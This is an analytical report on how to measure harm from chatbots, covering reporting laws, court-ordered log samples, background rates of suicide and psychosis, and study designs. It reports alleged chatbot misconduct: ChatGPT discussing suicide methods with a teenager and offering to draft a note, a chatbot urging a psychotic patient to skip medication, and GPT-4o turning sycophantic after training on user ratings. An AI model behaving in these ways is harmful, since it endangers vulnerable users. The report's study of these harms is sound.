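Two laws now require the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act covers models that pose "systemic risk", a category based mainly on the computing power used in training. California's SB 53 covers developers of similarly large models.

| | EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) | California's SB 53 |
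|---|---|---|
| In force? | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026; models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 | Since January 2026 |
| What triggers a report | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | Death or injury from loss of control, or from theft of or tampering with a model; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises such a risk |
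| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets ten days for a death | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Public counts | None required | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 |
| Use of the model | Not part of the incident report | Not part of the incident report |

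The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It was due to start in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone the main high-risk rules until at least December 2027. An ordinary chatbot would not usually count as high-risk.

SB 53 would miss most of the harms that chatbots are accused of causing. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot encouraged 500 users to kill themselves in 500 separate conversations, no incident would reach that threshold. The European definition could include one suicide, because it covers deaths that an AI system led to "directly or indirectly".

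That wording requires a judgement about cause, which the US crash order avoids. A car company has to report a death if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash, even if it believes the other driver was entirely to blame. A chatbot provider has to decide whether its model contributed to a suicide, and it has an obvious interest in concluding that it did not. A comparable rule for chatbots could require a report whenever a provider learns that a user died by suicide within, say, 30 days of a conversation about suicide. The regulator would receive reports of many deaths that the chatbot did not cause, but all companies would count the same thing.

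Providers would still miss some deaths, because when a user stops sending messages, they cannot tell whether the user has died, recovered or switched to a competitor. A robotaxi's sensors, by contrast, record a collision. Makers of some driver-assistance systems have a similar problem to chatbot providers, and depend on complaints and news stories to learn of crashes.

From July 2027, California's separate law on companion chatbots will require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the totals will be public. A total could rise because more users were in danger, because the chatbot had more users, or because it had begun to recommend helplines more readily. User numbers would at least help to test the second explanation, but the law does not require operators to report them.

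### What could stand in for miles

The simplest substitutes for miles are users, messages and hours of conversation, but they can rank products differently. Suppose chatbot A has 100 million daily users who each spend ten minutes a day on it, chatbot B has 20 million who each spend an hour, and each chatbot has 50 reported cases of harm in a year. B has five times as many cases per user. But A's users spend a total of 16.7 million hours a day on it and B's spend 20 million, so A has 20% more cases per hour. Hours may suit a harm that builds up during long use, such as a delusion. For dangerous medical advice, the number of conversations about medicines would be a better measure.

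Companies already publish some of these figures when the law makes them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly EU users every six months. Under this rule, OpenAI reported about 120 million users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025. That figure excludes people who only chat, so it is an unsuitable denominator for rates of suicide or delusion. However, the same rule could extend to the whole product.

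The measure of use also has to match the cases in place and time. Abraham and colleagues calculated a rate of 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but they took the incidents from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California. They warn that this limits comparisons with human drivers. Similarly, dividing reports to the EU's AI Office by a chatbot's worldwide users would make the rate look far too low.

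Researchers can sometimes estimate relative risk without any measure of use. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that reports under the US order, whether or not it publishes mileage. Part of its analysis uses quasi-induced exposure, a method in which crashes that a driver did little to cause stand in for miles. The more a fleet drives, the more often somebody else will run into it. The relative risk is then

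(crashes the fleet caused ÷ crashes others caused to the fleet) ÷ (the same ratio for human drivers)

In the figures from Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle twice and were hit 13 times in two-vehicle rear-end crashes, a ratio of 0.15. For human drivers the ratio is 1, because every such crash has one vehicle in front and one behind. Without mileage, the method therefore gives a relative risk of 0.15, while the actual mileage gives 0.09. Both show a large reduction, but the estimate without mileage is too high because other drivers also hit Waymo's cars about 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven ones. Because Waymo's cars hit another vehicle only twice, either estimate could be far from the true value.

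Hospitals could apply the same idea to chatbots by asking every emergency patient which ones they use and how much. Patients with broken arms would show how common heavy use is among people whose injury is unrelated to chatbots. If 10% of patients with a first episode of psychosis were heavy users of chatbot X, compared with 5% of patients of the same age and area with broken arms, the odds ratio would be about 2.1. Loneliness or lost sleep could produce that difference even if the chatbot had no effect, but the comparison would not require the provider to disclose how many users it has.

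## Evidence produced in lawsuits

A court can order a provider to hand over records that no reporting law covers. In US civil cases this happens during discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand relevant records from the other and question its witnesses under oath. If the provider objects, a judge decides whether the request is relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case.

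Discovery can produce one person's full transcript, a large sample of logs from many users, or a company's internal measurements. A transcript shows how a harm developed, while a log sample or internal measurements may show how often it occurs. In the lawsuits over deaths and delusions, the public has mostly seen excerpts from transcripts. The largest log samples have come from a copyright dispute.

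### One person's transcript

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They had found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone, so they could quote from them before discovery began. Their complaint gives these counts:

| What the complaint counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Mentions of suicide by Adam | 213 |
| Mentions of suicide by ChatGPT | 1,275 |
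| Messages that OpenAI's systems flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Of these, flagged with more than 50% confidence | 181 |
| Of these, flagged with more than 90% confidence | 23 |

The counts are allegations, and some would be hard to interpret even if both sides accepted them. By these counts, ChatGPT mentioned suicide about six times as often as Adam did, but its replies are usually longer than users' messages, and a reply that recommends a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. The parents' case depends more on particular replies, in which they allege ChatGPT discussed methods with their son and offered to draft a suicide note.

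The flags are better evidence of what OpenAI could have known, but a company that acted only on flags above 90% confidence would have had 23 warnings instead of 377.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats, which needed more context. It said that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides' counts could be right, because over several months a chatbot can recommend help many times and also give dangerous replies.

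OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal. This protects the family's privacy, but the public sees only the passages that the two sides chose. A neutral expert could code the full transcripts using definitions both sides accept, and the court could publish the totals without the text.

The family's lawyers could also ask how many other accounts had as many flagged messages over the same number of months, and what OpenAI did about them. The answer would show whether Adam's account was one of a dozen such accounts or one of 100,000. OpenAI would not know how many of those users had died, so estimating their risk of death would require matching accounts to death records.

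### Which cases reach court

Much of the litigation comes from a small number of law firms and advocacy groups. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts four suits that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed in October, on top of a dozen earlier ones. A San Francisco court is handling many of these together as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". Coordination should let the plaintiffs seek OpenAI's records jointly instead of separately in each case.

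The number of suits is a poor guide to the number of people harmed. A death leads to a suit only if relatives can get into the person's account, suspect the chatbot and find a lawyer. Lawyers choose the cases they think they can win. Suppose 1,000 people discussed suicide with a chatbot before they died, and the chatbot encouraged suicide in ten of those cases. If every suit came from those ten families, a researcher who studied only lawsuits would find encouragement in 100% of cases instead of 1%.

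Lawyers may also prefer clients with no history of mental illness, because the defendant then has fewer other explanations for the harm. Tech Justice Law (2026) says Mathias Habib died at 15 after about three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. It describes him as healthy, with no history of mental illness, and says the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. These are the plaintiffs' claims. If firms tend to turn away people with long psychiatric histories, lawsuits will make harm among previously healthy users look more typical than it is. In the Vanderbilt hospital records, by contrast, nearly all the patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use had previously taken psychiatric medication.

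Settlements further limit the evidence, because internal documents may never become public when a case ends before trial. In January 2026, for example, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle suits by several families, including that of a 14-year-old boy from Florida who had died by suicide. Companies have the most reason to settle when their internal documents are damaging, so the cases that do reach trial may understate what companies knew.

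### The states' suits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. They allege that the company made unfounded claims of safety while its products encouraged suicide, violence and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They also warn that software agents could commit computer crimes.

A state can often demand documents before it sues, so these complaints could have contained new company data. Bernard and Hendrix instead describe evidence such as whistleblower warnings, the design of the products, and OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. This evidence may show that OpenAI knew of a danger, but it does not show how often users were harmed.

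The eight suits are not independent sources, because the states coordinated them, used the same outside lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages. The suits may be most useful for measurement later, if judges order OpenAI to produce internal figures. Judges in nine states could now do so, counting Florida, which sued in June.

### Twenty million conversations

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI in a federal court in New York for using their articles without permission. They want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces those articles for users, a statistical problem similar to estimating how often it harms users. Their expert expected relevant text in only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations.

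In May 2025 the news organisations proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million. The news organisations asked the court for 120 million, then accepted 20 million as a start. In August they chose the conversations from a list of metadata (such as dates) that OpenAI had supplied. At the expected rates, the sample would contain between 200 and 1,200 relevant conversations.

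That October, OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the matches. It would use keywords and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of consecutive words that also appear in an article. For the other conversations, it would supply classifier results but not the text. In an objection filed in December, OpenAI (2025) argued that this would meet the needs of the case and spare millions of uninvolved users. It pointed out that removing names and numbers from a chat leaves the medical or financial details in place. It cited AOL, which released the searches of 650,000 anonymised users in 2006. Reporters at The New York Times identified one of them from her searches.

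Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs because conversations without any copied text could still be relevant to its defence of "fair use", a rule in US law that permits some copying without a licence. If OpenAI wants to argue that people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes other than copying, the other side needs to see those uses. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he found that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance. He relied on the reduced size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order that restricts use of the data.

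Having the whole sample, not just the matches, is even more important for measuring harm. Copied articles contain predictable words, but a suicidal user may write only that they are tired of waking up. A keyword search would miss that message, and reviewers who saw only the matches could not estimate how many others were missed. With the whole sample, they can read a random selection of the unmatched conversations and correct the count. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) makes a similar point about fairness, that if one side controls the search, the other cannot check whether the results are complete.

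Reports give different figures for the sample's share of ChatGPT's logs. Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025) put it at 1%, and a second article in National Law Review (2026) put it at 0.5%. Those shares would imply totals of two billion and four billion conversations. Wang's order of December 2025 refers to "tens of billions", which makes the sample at most about 0.2% of the total, or 0.1% if there were 20 billion.

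In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce many more conversations, 88 million according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) and Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026). The figure of 78 million that appears elsewhere counts only one of two datasets. In a later motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the news organisations call themselves, list one dataset of 78 million conversations and another of 10 million.

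Other AI companies have faced similar demands. In a case brought by music publishers, Anthropic offered a sample of five million prompts and replies. Microsoft is to share 8.1 million logs from its Copilot assistant in the New York litigation, according to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*.

### What a random sample could show

Suppose the 20 million conversations were a true random sample, and a harm occurred in one conversation per million. The sample would contain about 20 cases. A count of 20 is statistically compatible with a long-run average of 12 to 31, so the estimated rate would be between 0.6 and 1.5 per million. If there were 20 billion conversations in total, that range would mean about 12,000 to 31,000 cases. The table shows how precision depends on sample size.

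| Conversations in the sample | Expected cases at one per million | 95% interval for the rate, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 0.03–5.6 |
| 20 million (agreed) | 20 | 0.6–1.5 |
| 120 million (requested in July 2025) | 120 | 0.8–1.2 |
| 1.4 billion (first proposed) | 1,400 | 0.95–1.05 |

If reviewers found no cases among the 20 million, they could use the rule of three to rule out a rate above 0.15 per million with 95% confidence. This assumes they would recognise every case.

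In practice, reviewers would need a classifier. A classifier with a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would flag about 2,000 harmless conversations along with the real cases. Reading all the flagged conversations at ten minutes each would take about 340 hours, which is affordable in a major lawsuit. Finding any cases the classifier missed would cost much more.

The sample would be excellent for studying more common conditions. If 0.05% of conversations contained signs of suicidal thinking, the sample would include about 10,000 such conversations, enough to compare months and models. For example, a researcher could check whether replies to suicidal users changed after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

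### Why nobody has used the logs this way

The most immediate obstacle is the protective order, which restricts use of the logs to the copyright litigation. The news organisations' lawyers can search the logs but may not copy or print anything that isn't directly relevant. A psychiatrist who wanted to count delusions in the logs would need the court's permission, and OpenAI could object that its users' conversations were being used for a new purpose.

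The sample also covers the wrong period for many of the harms at issue. It runs from December 2022 to November 2024, so it ends before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o and before most of the dated harms in the Human Line Project's accounts. It would also miss the last months of Adam Raine's conversations. The 88 million conversations are older still, because they predate OpenAI's filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing articles. OpenAI had assembled the set of 78 million by June 2023. An estimate from this larger collection would have a narrower interval, with 88 cases instead of 20, but it would describe early users and early models.

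Harms that develop over many conversations would be almost impossible to detect in the sample, because the parties sampled conversations rather than people and OpenAI's process removes numeric identifiers. Suppose the sample contains one conversation in 1,000, and a man's delusion grows over 300 conversations. There is a 74% chance that the sample includes none of them, a 22% chance that it includes exactly one, and a 4% chance that it includes two or more. Even with two or more, a reader might be unable to tell that they came from the same man.

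A sample drawn for the ChatGPT injury cases could avoid this by selecting users and keeping all of each user's conversations together under a code number. If the average user had 200 conversations, 100,000 users would supply 20 million. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 would appear in about ten of the sampled users, with an interval of roughly 5 to 18. But complete histories are easier to trace to a person, so a court might want experts to analyse them on OpenAI's premises. Plaintiffs in California could cite a federal ruling in New York to argue for a whole sample instead of search results, although the ruling does not bind the California court.

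The 20 million conversations may also not closely resemble ordinary use, because the sample leaves out deleted conversations, temporary chats and Enterprise accounts. People may be especially likely to delete conversations about suicide or to have them in temporary chats. If half of all conversations about suicide were deleted or temporary, even a very large sample would show only about half the true rate.

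In a July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs allege further gaps in the sample. They say OpenAI replaced over a million of the chosen conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They put the total at 10% of the sample, although these figures add up to closer to 9%. They also allege that OpenAI deleted billions of other conversations it had a duty to keep, some of them after Wang ordered it in May 2025 to preserve its logs. OpenAI replied in August that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026) and accused them of avoiding the need to prove their case.

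Losing 9% of the sample at random would make little difference to a harm rate. Of 20 harm cases, about two would be lost, and the replacement conversations would contain about two others on average. The losses would matter more if they were related to the harm. For instance, if the processing error mainly affected very long conversations, the sample would lose many of those in which delusions tend to develop.

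Redacting data to protect privacy can also make it useless. OpenAI first produced the sample in December 2025 with 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 per conversation. Wang called it unusable, and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. Heavy redaction would cause even more trouble for a researcher studying delusions than for a copyright lawyer. If software has removed every name, the researcher may be unable to tell whether a user is afraid of her former husband or of a film star she has never met.

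The News Plaintiffs no longer treat the sample of 20 million conversations as representative. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on it but still let them use individual conversations to show how ChatGPT works. OpenAI called the additional conversations "non-representative" when it opposed producing them. Anyone who estimated a harm rate from either collection would have to answer these objections.

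### What companies measure for themselves

Internal measurements may be enough to answer a question about harm without anyone reading logs. In the best-known example, staff at Meta's Instagram ran a large survey in 2021, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, which asked users what had happened to them on Instagram in the previous seven days. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who had returned as a consultant, described the results to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023. That year, 33 states included the results in a complaint against Meta, alongside the much smaller figures the company had published for the third quarter of 2021.

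| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Published: share of content views that broke Instagram's rules on suicide and self-injury | Less than 0.05% |
| Survey: users who had seen self-harm content in the previous seven days | 6.7% |
| Survey: users aged 13 to 15 who had seen such content in the previous seven days | 8.4% |

The survey figure for all users is more than 130 times the published one. The states allege that publishing only the share of views misled the public about how often people encountered such content. Meta replied that its published figures and its surveys measure different things.

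Meta is right that the figures do not contradict each other. A person who looks at 20 posts a day sees 140 a week. If 0.05% of views were of rule-breaking posts and these were scattered at random, the chance of seeing at least one in a week would be

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^140 ≈ 6.8%

This almost exactly matches the survey result. At 100 posts a day, the chance would be about 30%, well above what users reported. The true share of views may have been much lower than 0.05%, or a small group of users may have seen most of the posts.

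The definitions also differ. Meta's rules allow people to describe their own experience of self-harm when seeking support, so a user could truthfully report seeing self-harm content that broke no rule. Memory adds errors in both directions, because some people forget a post within days and others count one they saw three weeks earlier.

A survey can also detect harms that a count of views would miss. In the same survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Such an advance may be a private message that breaks no rule when a moderator reads it on its own, but the recipient knows it came from a stranger twice their age.

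The share of users is more useful to a parent who wants to know how many teenagers encounter self-harm content. The share of views is better for checking whether Meta removes rule-breaking posts before many people see them. But the share of views can fall while the number of affected users stays the same, for example if everyone starts watching more harmless videos.

Lawyers in the ChatGPT cases could ask OpenAI for any similar survey of its users, and for the number of flagged conversations per user, which outsiders need to convert its published rates. They would need the full questionnaire, the response rate and the results of every round, because otherwise each side could quote only the month that suits it. But discovery mostly covers existing records. OpenAI's investigators did not at first search conversations for signs of distress, so the company has no counts from that period that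 a court could order it to produce. Companies that expect plaintiffs to read their surveys may also decide not to run them unless a regulator requires it.

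## Whether the AI caused the harm

Even a company's complete records would not show whether its product caused a death or a delusion. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will kill themselves or become psychotic for reasons unrelated to the product. The background rate is how often such events would occur among users if the AI had no effect.

### How many cases to expect anyway

The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, an age-adjusted rate of 8.9 per 100,000 (IASP, *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts*, 2025). *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled 44 estimates to get a rate of 26.6 first cases of psychosis per 100,000 adults a year (95% interval 22.0–31.7). The table applies these rates, and some of the extreme estimates behind the psychosis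 average, to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in October 2025.

| Event and rate used | Rate per 100,000 a year | Expected cases among 800 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, worldwide | 8.9 | 71,000 |
| First psychosis, pooled estimate | 26.6 | 213,000 |
| First psychosis, lowest estimate (Santiago, Spain) | 6.3 | 50,000 |
| First psychosis, highest estimate (United States) | 90.0 | 720,000 |
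| First psychosis, if all users were 18–24 | 44.2 | 354,000 |
| First psychosis, if all users were 60–64 | 5.5 | 44,000 |

The age-specific rates come from *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study*, which covered 17 areas in six countries. If chatbot users are younger than adults in general, more of them will become psychotic whatever the chatbot does. If we assume a rate of 18 per 100,000 for everyone over 24, raising the share of 18–24-year-olds from 15% to 40% raises the average rate by 30% and the pooled estimate from 213,000 to about 277,000. In most countries, a younger population would lower the expected number of suicides, because suicide rates tend to rise with age.

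If ChatGPT's weekly users died by suicide at the worldwide rate, about 1,370 would do so in an average week. Many of them would have used the chatbot in their last days, so a recent conversation is weak evidence that it contributed to a death unless the content is incriminating. OpenAI's estimate that 560,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania doesn't establish causation either. Only about 4,100 first episodes of psychosis would be expected among all weekly users each week, but the 560,000 also include people who have been ill for years.

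The background rate does not rule out harm from the chatbot either. If chatbots raised both rates by 5%, about 3,600 more users would die by suicide each year and 10,600 more would become psychotic. Neither increase would be easy to see. In a country of ten million people, about 2,660 first psychoses would be expected each year, and chance alone typically moves that number by about 50. A 5% effect would add 133 cases if everyone used chatbots, which might be noticeable, but only 33 if a quarter of people did, which would be indistinguishable from chance variation.

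The background rate also changes for other reasons. HealthDay's *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts* (2026) describes a study of 12 million people in Ontario, where the incidence of psychotic disorders among 14- to 20-year-olds rose by 60% between 1997 and 2023. That is about 1.8% a year, and almost all of the rise happened before ChatGPT existed. Within three years, a trend like that would raise incidence by more than a 5% chatbot effect would. Recording methods affect the measured rate even more. Jongsma and colleagues found that studies using population registers reported far higher rates of some disorders than studies that counted people arriving at psychiatric services.

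### Harms that did not happen

Chatbots may also prevent deaths, but prevented deaths leave no record. A man who puts away his pills after a chatbot persuades him to call his sister will not appear in a lawsuit, a hospital note or an incident database, and he may never tell anyone. If chatbots contributed to 3,600 suicides a year and prevented another 3,600, the national suicide count would not change, while the records of harm would contain only the first group.

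Death rates and randomised trials measure the net effect, the harm caused minus the harm prevented. Transcripts and court documents are evidence about the harm caused. A government deciding whether teenagers should have access to chatbots needs to know the net effect. An engineer trying to stop a model from encouraging suicide needs to know about the harm caused, and so does a bereaved family, since lives saved elsewhere do not make a dangerous reply acceptable.

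### When the illness comes first

A 19-year-old man entered a psychosis treatment programme believing that online media carried coded messages about his "mission". Six weeks into treatment he had improved little, and he was spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) reports that Noah repeatedly agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses of his antipsychotic.

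His psychosis began before his heavy chatbot use, but someone reading a survey that recorded both could easily get the order wrong. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect leads to the supposed cause. People who are becoming psychotic often withdraw from friends and sleep badly, and a chatbot is available at any hour. Although reverse causation explains why he started using the chatbot heavily, it may still have harmed him afterwards by keeping him off his medication.

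There is evidence of reverse causation for milder conditions. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* found that, among Chinese adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* surveyed 20,847 people and found that daily AI users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. It surveyed them at a single point in time, so it can't show whether the depression or the AI use came first. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, also questioned people only once, so the same uncertainty applies to psychosis risk.

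In the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, the median length of chatbot use was 12 months and the median length of symptoms was four months. Many people had therefore probably used a chatbot before they became ill. When their use became heavy matters more, but few accounts give that date. The high share of first episodes among the Vanderbilt patients could also reflect reverse causation, if people in the early stages of psychosis are especially drawn to chatbots.

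Confounding is a separate problem, in which a third factor, such as age, makes both chatbot use and illness more likely. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites RAND data showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, and those are the peak years for the onset of psychosis. Using the same illustrative rates as before, suppose 20% of 18–24-year-olds and 5% of older adults are heavy users. The rate of psychosis would then be 35% higher among heavy users than among everyone else, even if chatbots had no effect. Researchers can easily adjust for age, but loneliness, cannabis use and lost sleep are harder to adjust for because few datasets record them well.

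### Following users and looking back from cases

A cohort study follows people who use chatbots to different degrees and compares what happens to them. *Living with AI Companions* followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, partly because people spent less time with other humans. Of the 439 who answered both surveys, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The researchers counted these people's later use as zero and found similar results when they left them out.

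A study of 439 people can detect changes in well-being, which everyone has to some degree. It is too small to provide evidence about psychosis, because a group that size would be expected to have about 0.1 first cases in a year.

A case-control study needs far fewer people, because it starts with those who are already ill. If 10% of the healthy comparison group were heavy users, a study with about 280 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of psychosis. A region of 1.4 million people, the size of the one in the Danish hospital study, should have about 370 first psychoses a year, so it could supply enough cases.

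Timing is the main difficulty, because heavy chatbot use in the month before diagnosis may be a symptom of the illness. Researchers would need to establish when the first signs of illness appeared, ideally from relatives as well as the patient, and then measure chatbot use before that date. Chat logs would be much better for this than memory because they carry timestamps. If patients' use exceeded that of the comparison group only in the final weeks, reverse causation would be the more likely explanation. A difference already present a year earlier would point more towards the chatbot, or towards some long-standing trait such as loneliness.

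### Comparing people with themselves

Self-controlled studies compare each person with themselves, which removes the influence of long-standing traits. Researchers include only people who have had a crisis, divide each person's year into periods of heavier and lighter chatbot use, and check whether crises happen more often in the heavier periods.

Take 100 people who each had one psychiatric crisis during a year in which they used a chatbot heavily for three months. If 40 crises fell in the heavy months and 60 in the other nine, the rate ratio is

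(40 ÷ 300 person-months) ÷ (60 ÷ 900 person-months) = 2

Crises were twice as frequent during heavy use, but the AI may not have caused them. For example, a bereavement in March could have led to both heavy use and a crisis.

The design allows a partial check on reverse causation. Suppose 20 of the 40 crises came in the first two weeks of heavy use, when illness may have been driving the use. Leaving out those two weeks removes 20 crises and about 50 person-months, and the ratio falls to (20 ÷ 250) ÷ (60 ÷ 900), or 1.2. Most of the apparent effect would then come from the two weeks that are hardest to interpret. However, the check also discards any real harm that happens quickly. Suicide needs a modified method, because a person who dies has no later months to compare.

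### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change to a chatbot offers another comparison, because millions of people get a different product on the same day without choosing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-known example, which lasted only a few days. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was too sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

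OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more answers that score highly. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it before release liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy.

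About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At the pooled background rate, about 1,460 of them would have had a first episode of psychosis during any four days. If someone had linked users to medical records, an increase of 10%, or 146 cases, would have been too large to attribute to chance. Nobody has published such linked data. Any effect might also have taken weeks to appear, since delusions often develop slowly.

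The available evidence is much weaker. Morrin and colleagues had onset dates for 86 people, and most fell between April and September 2025. Several things happened in those months:

| Possible explanation | Expected pattern of onsets | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The withdrawn update | A rise in late April and the following weeks | Poorly for the summer, unless four days of exposure had long-delayed effects |
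| GPT-4o's general tendency to flatter | More cases from its release in May 2024 | Does not explain why most onsets came a year later |
| Memory across chats, introduced in April 2025 | A rise from April that continues | Fits the start of the cluster, but not an early end |
| Growth in use | A steady rise through the autumn and winter | Fits only if many later cases had not yet been reported |
| Press attention | More reports of illnesses that began shortly before or during the coverage | Fits well, but does not rule out a real increase |

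Late cases were probably missing. The support group's form opened on 7 August 2025 and the data end on 2 February 2026, so someone who became ill in December had little time to recover and write in. For example, onsets might have risen exactly in line with use, from an average of 550 million weekly users in the second quarter to 700 million in the third and 850 million in the fourth. If 90%, 70% and 35% of the eventual reports of onsets in those quarters had arrived by February, the reports would be in the ratio 495 to 490 to 298. The second and third quarters would stand out even though the risk per user had never changed.

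Press coverage followed almost the same timeline. The earliest news story about chatbot delusions that Pierre and colleagues cite is from 4 May 2025. They also cite two from June, one from July and two from the first days of August, one of them published the day after the form opened. Families whose crisis came that spring were probably more likely to connect it to a chatbot than families whose crisis came in 2023.

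A chatbot's memory could plausibly contribute to harm by carrying a delusion from one conversation into the next. OpenAI reported that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory also remained available after OpenAI withdrew the update. Comparing users with memory on and off would help show whether it contributes, but people who turn it on may already be more attached to the chatbot.

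The clustering is therefore only weak evidence that the April update in particular caused the harm. The concentration of Vanderbilt's cases after GPT-4o's release is weak evidence against that model for the same reason, because use was also growing then. Worrying conversations also became more common among those that Claude users rated, and the rise sharpened around June 2025, which suggests that some of the causes were not specific to OpenAI.

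OpenAI could run a far better test by applying the same classifier to random samples of users from before, during and after the update. It could then take the change among users of the updated model and subtract the change among users of a model that stayed the same. If signs of delusion rose from 7 to 9 per 10,000 users of the updated model and from 6 to 7 per 10,000 users of the unchanged one, the estimated effect of the update would be an increase of 1 per 10,000. OpenAI had also released four other major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, and each could provide another comparison.

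### Randomised trials

Randomisation deals with both confounding and reverse causation, because chance decides who gets which chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports a four-week trial that OpenAI and MIT ran with about 1,000 people. The trial compared text, a neutral voice and a more engaging voice. It also varied whether people discussed personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. It measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

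*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that, across all groups, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely but also socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. Every group used a chatbot, so randomisation can show whether one kind of chatbot use has a different effect from another, but not whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one. The researchers note that holidays or the season could explain the overall changes in loneliness and socialising.

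A newer trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), included that comparison. For three weeks, one group talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day while the other played word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Its users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one week and after two. The result is reassuring mainly about light use, because many accounts of delusion involve all-night sessions.

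Neither trial could have detected an effect on psychosis. A thousand people followed for four weeks add up to 77 person-years, which would produce about 0.02 first episodes of psychosis on average. Even if chatbots multiplied the risk by ten, the chance of seeing no cases would be about 80%.

The number of people needed in each arm of a trial, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

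n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the risks without and with the chatbot. The results for a one-year trial are discouraging:

| Effect to detect over one year | People needed per arm |
|---|---|
| First psychosis doubles, from 26.6 to 53.2 per 100,000 | 89,000 |
| Suicide doubles, from 8.9 to 17.8 per 100,000 | 265,000 |
| First psychosis rises by 5% | 24 million |

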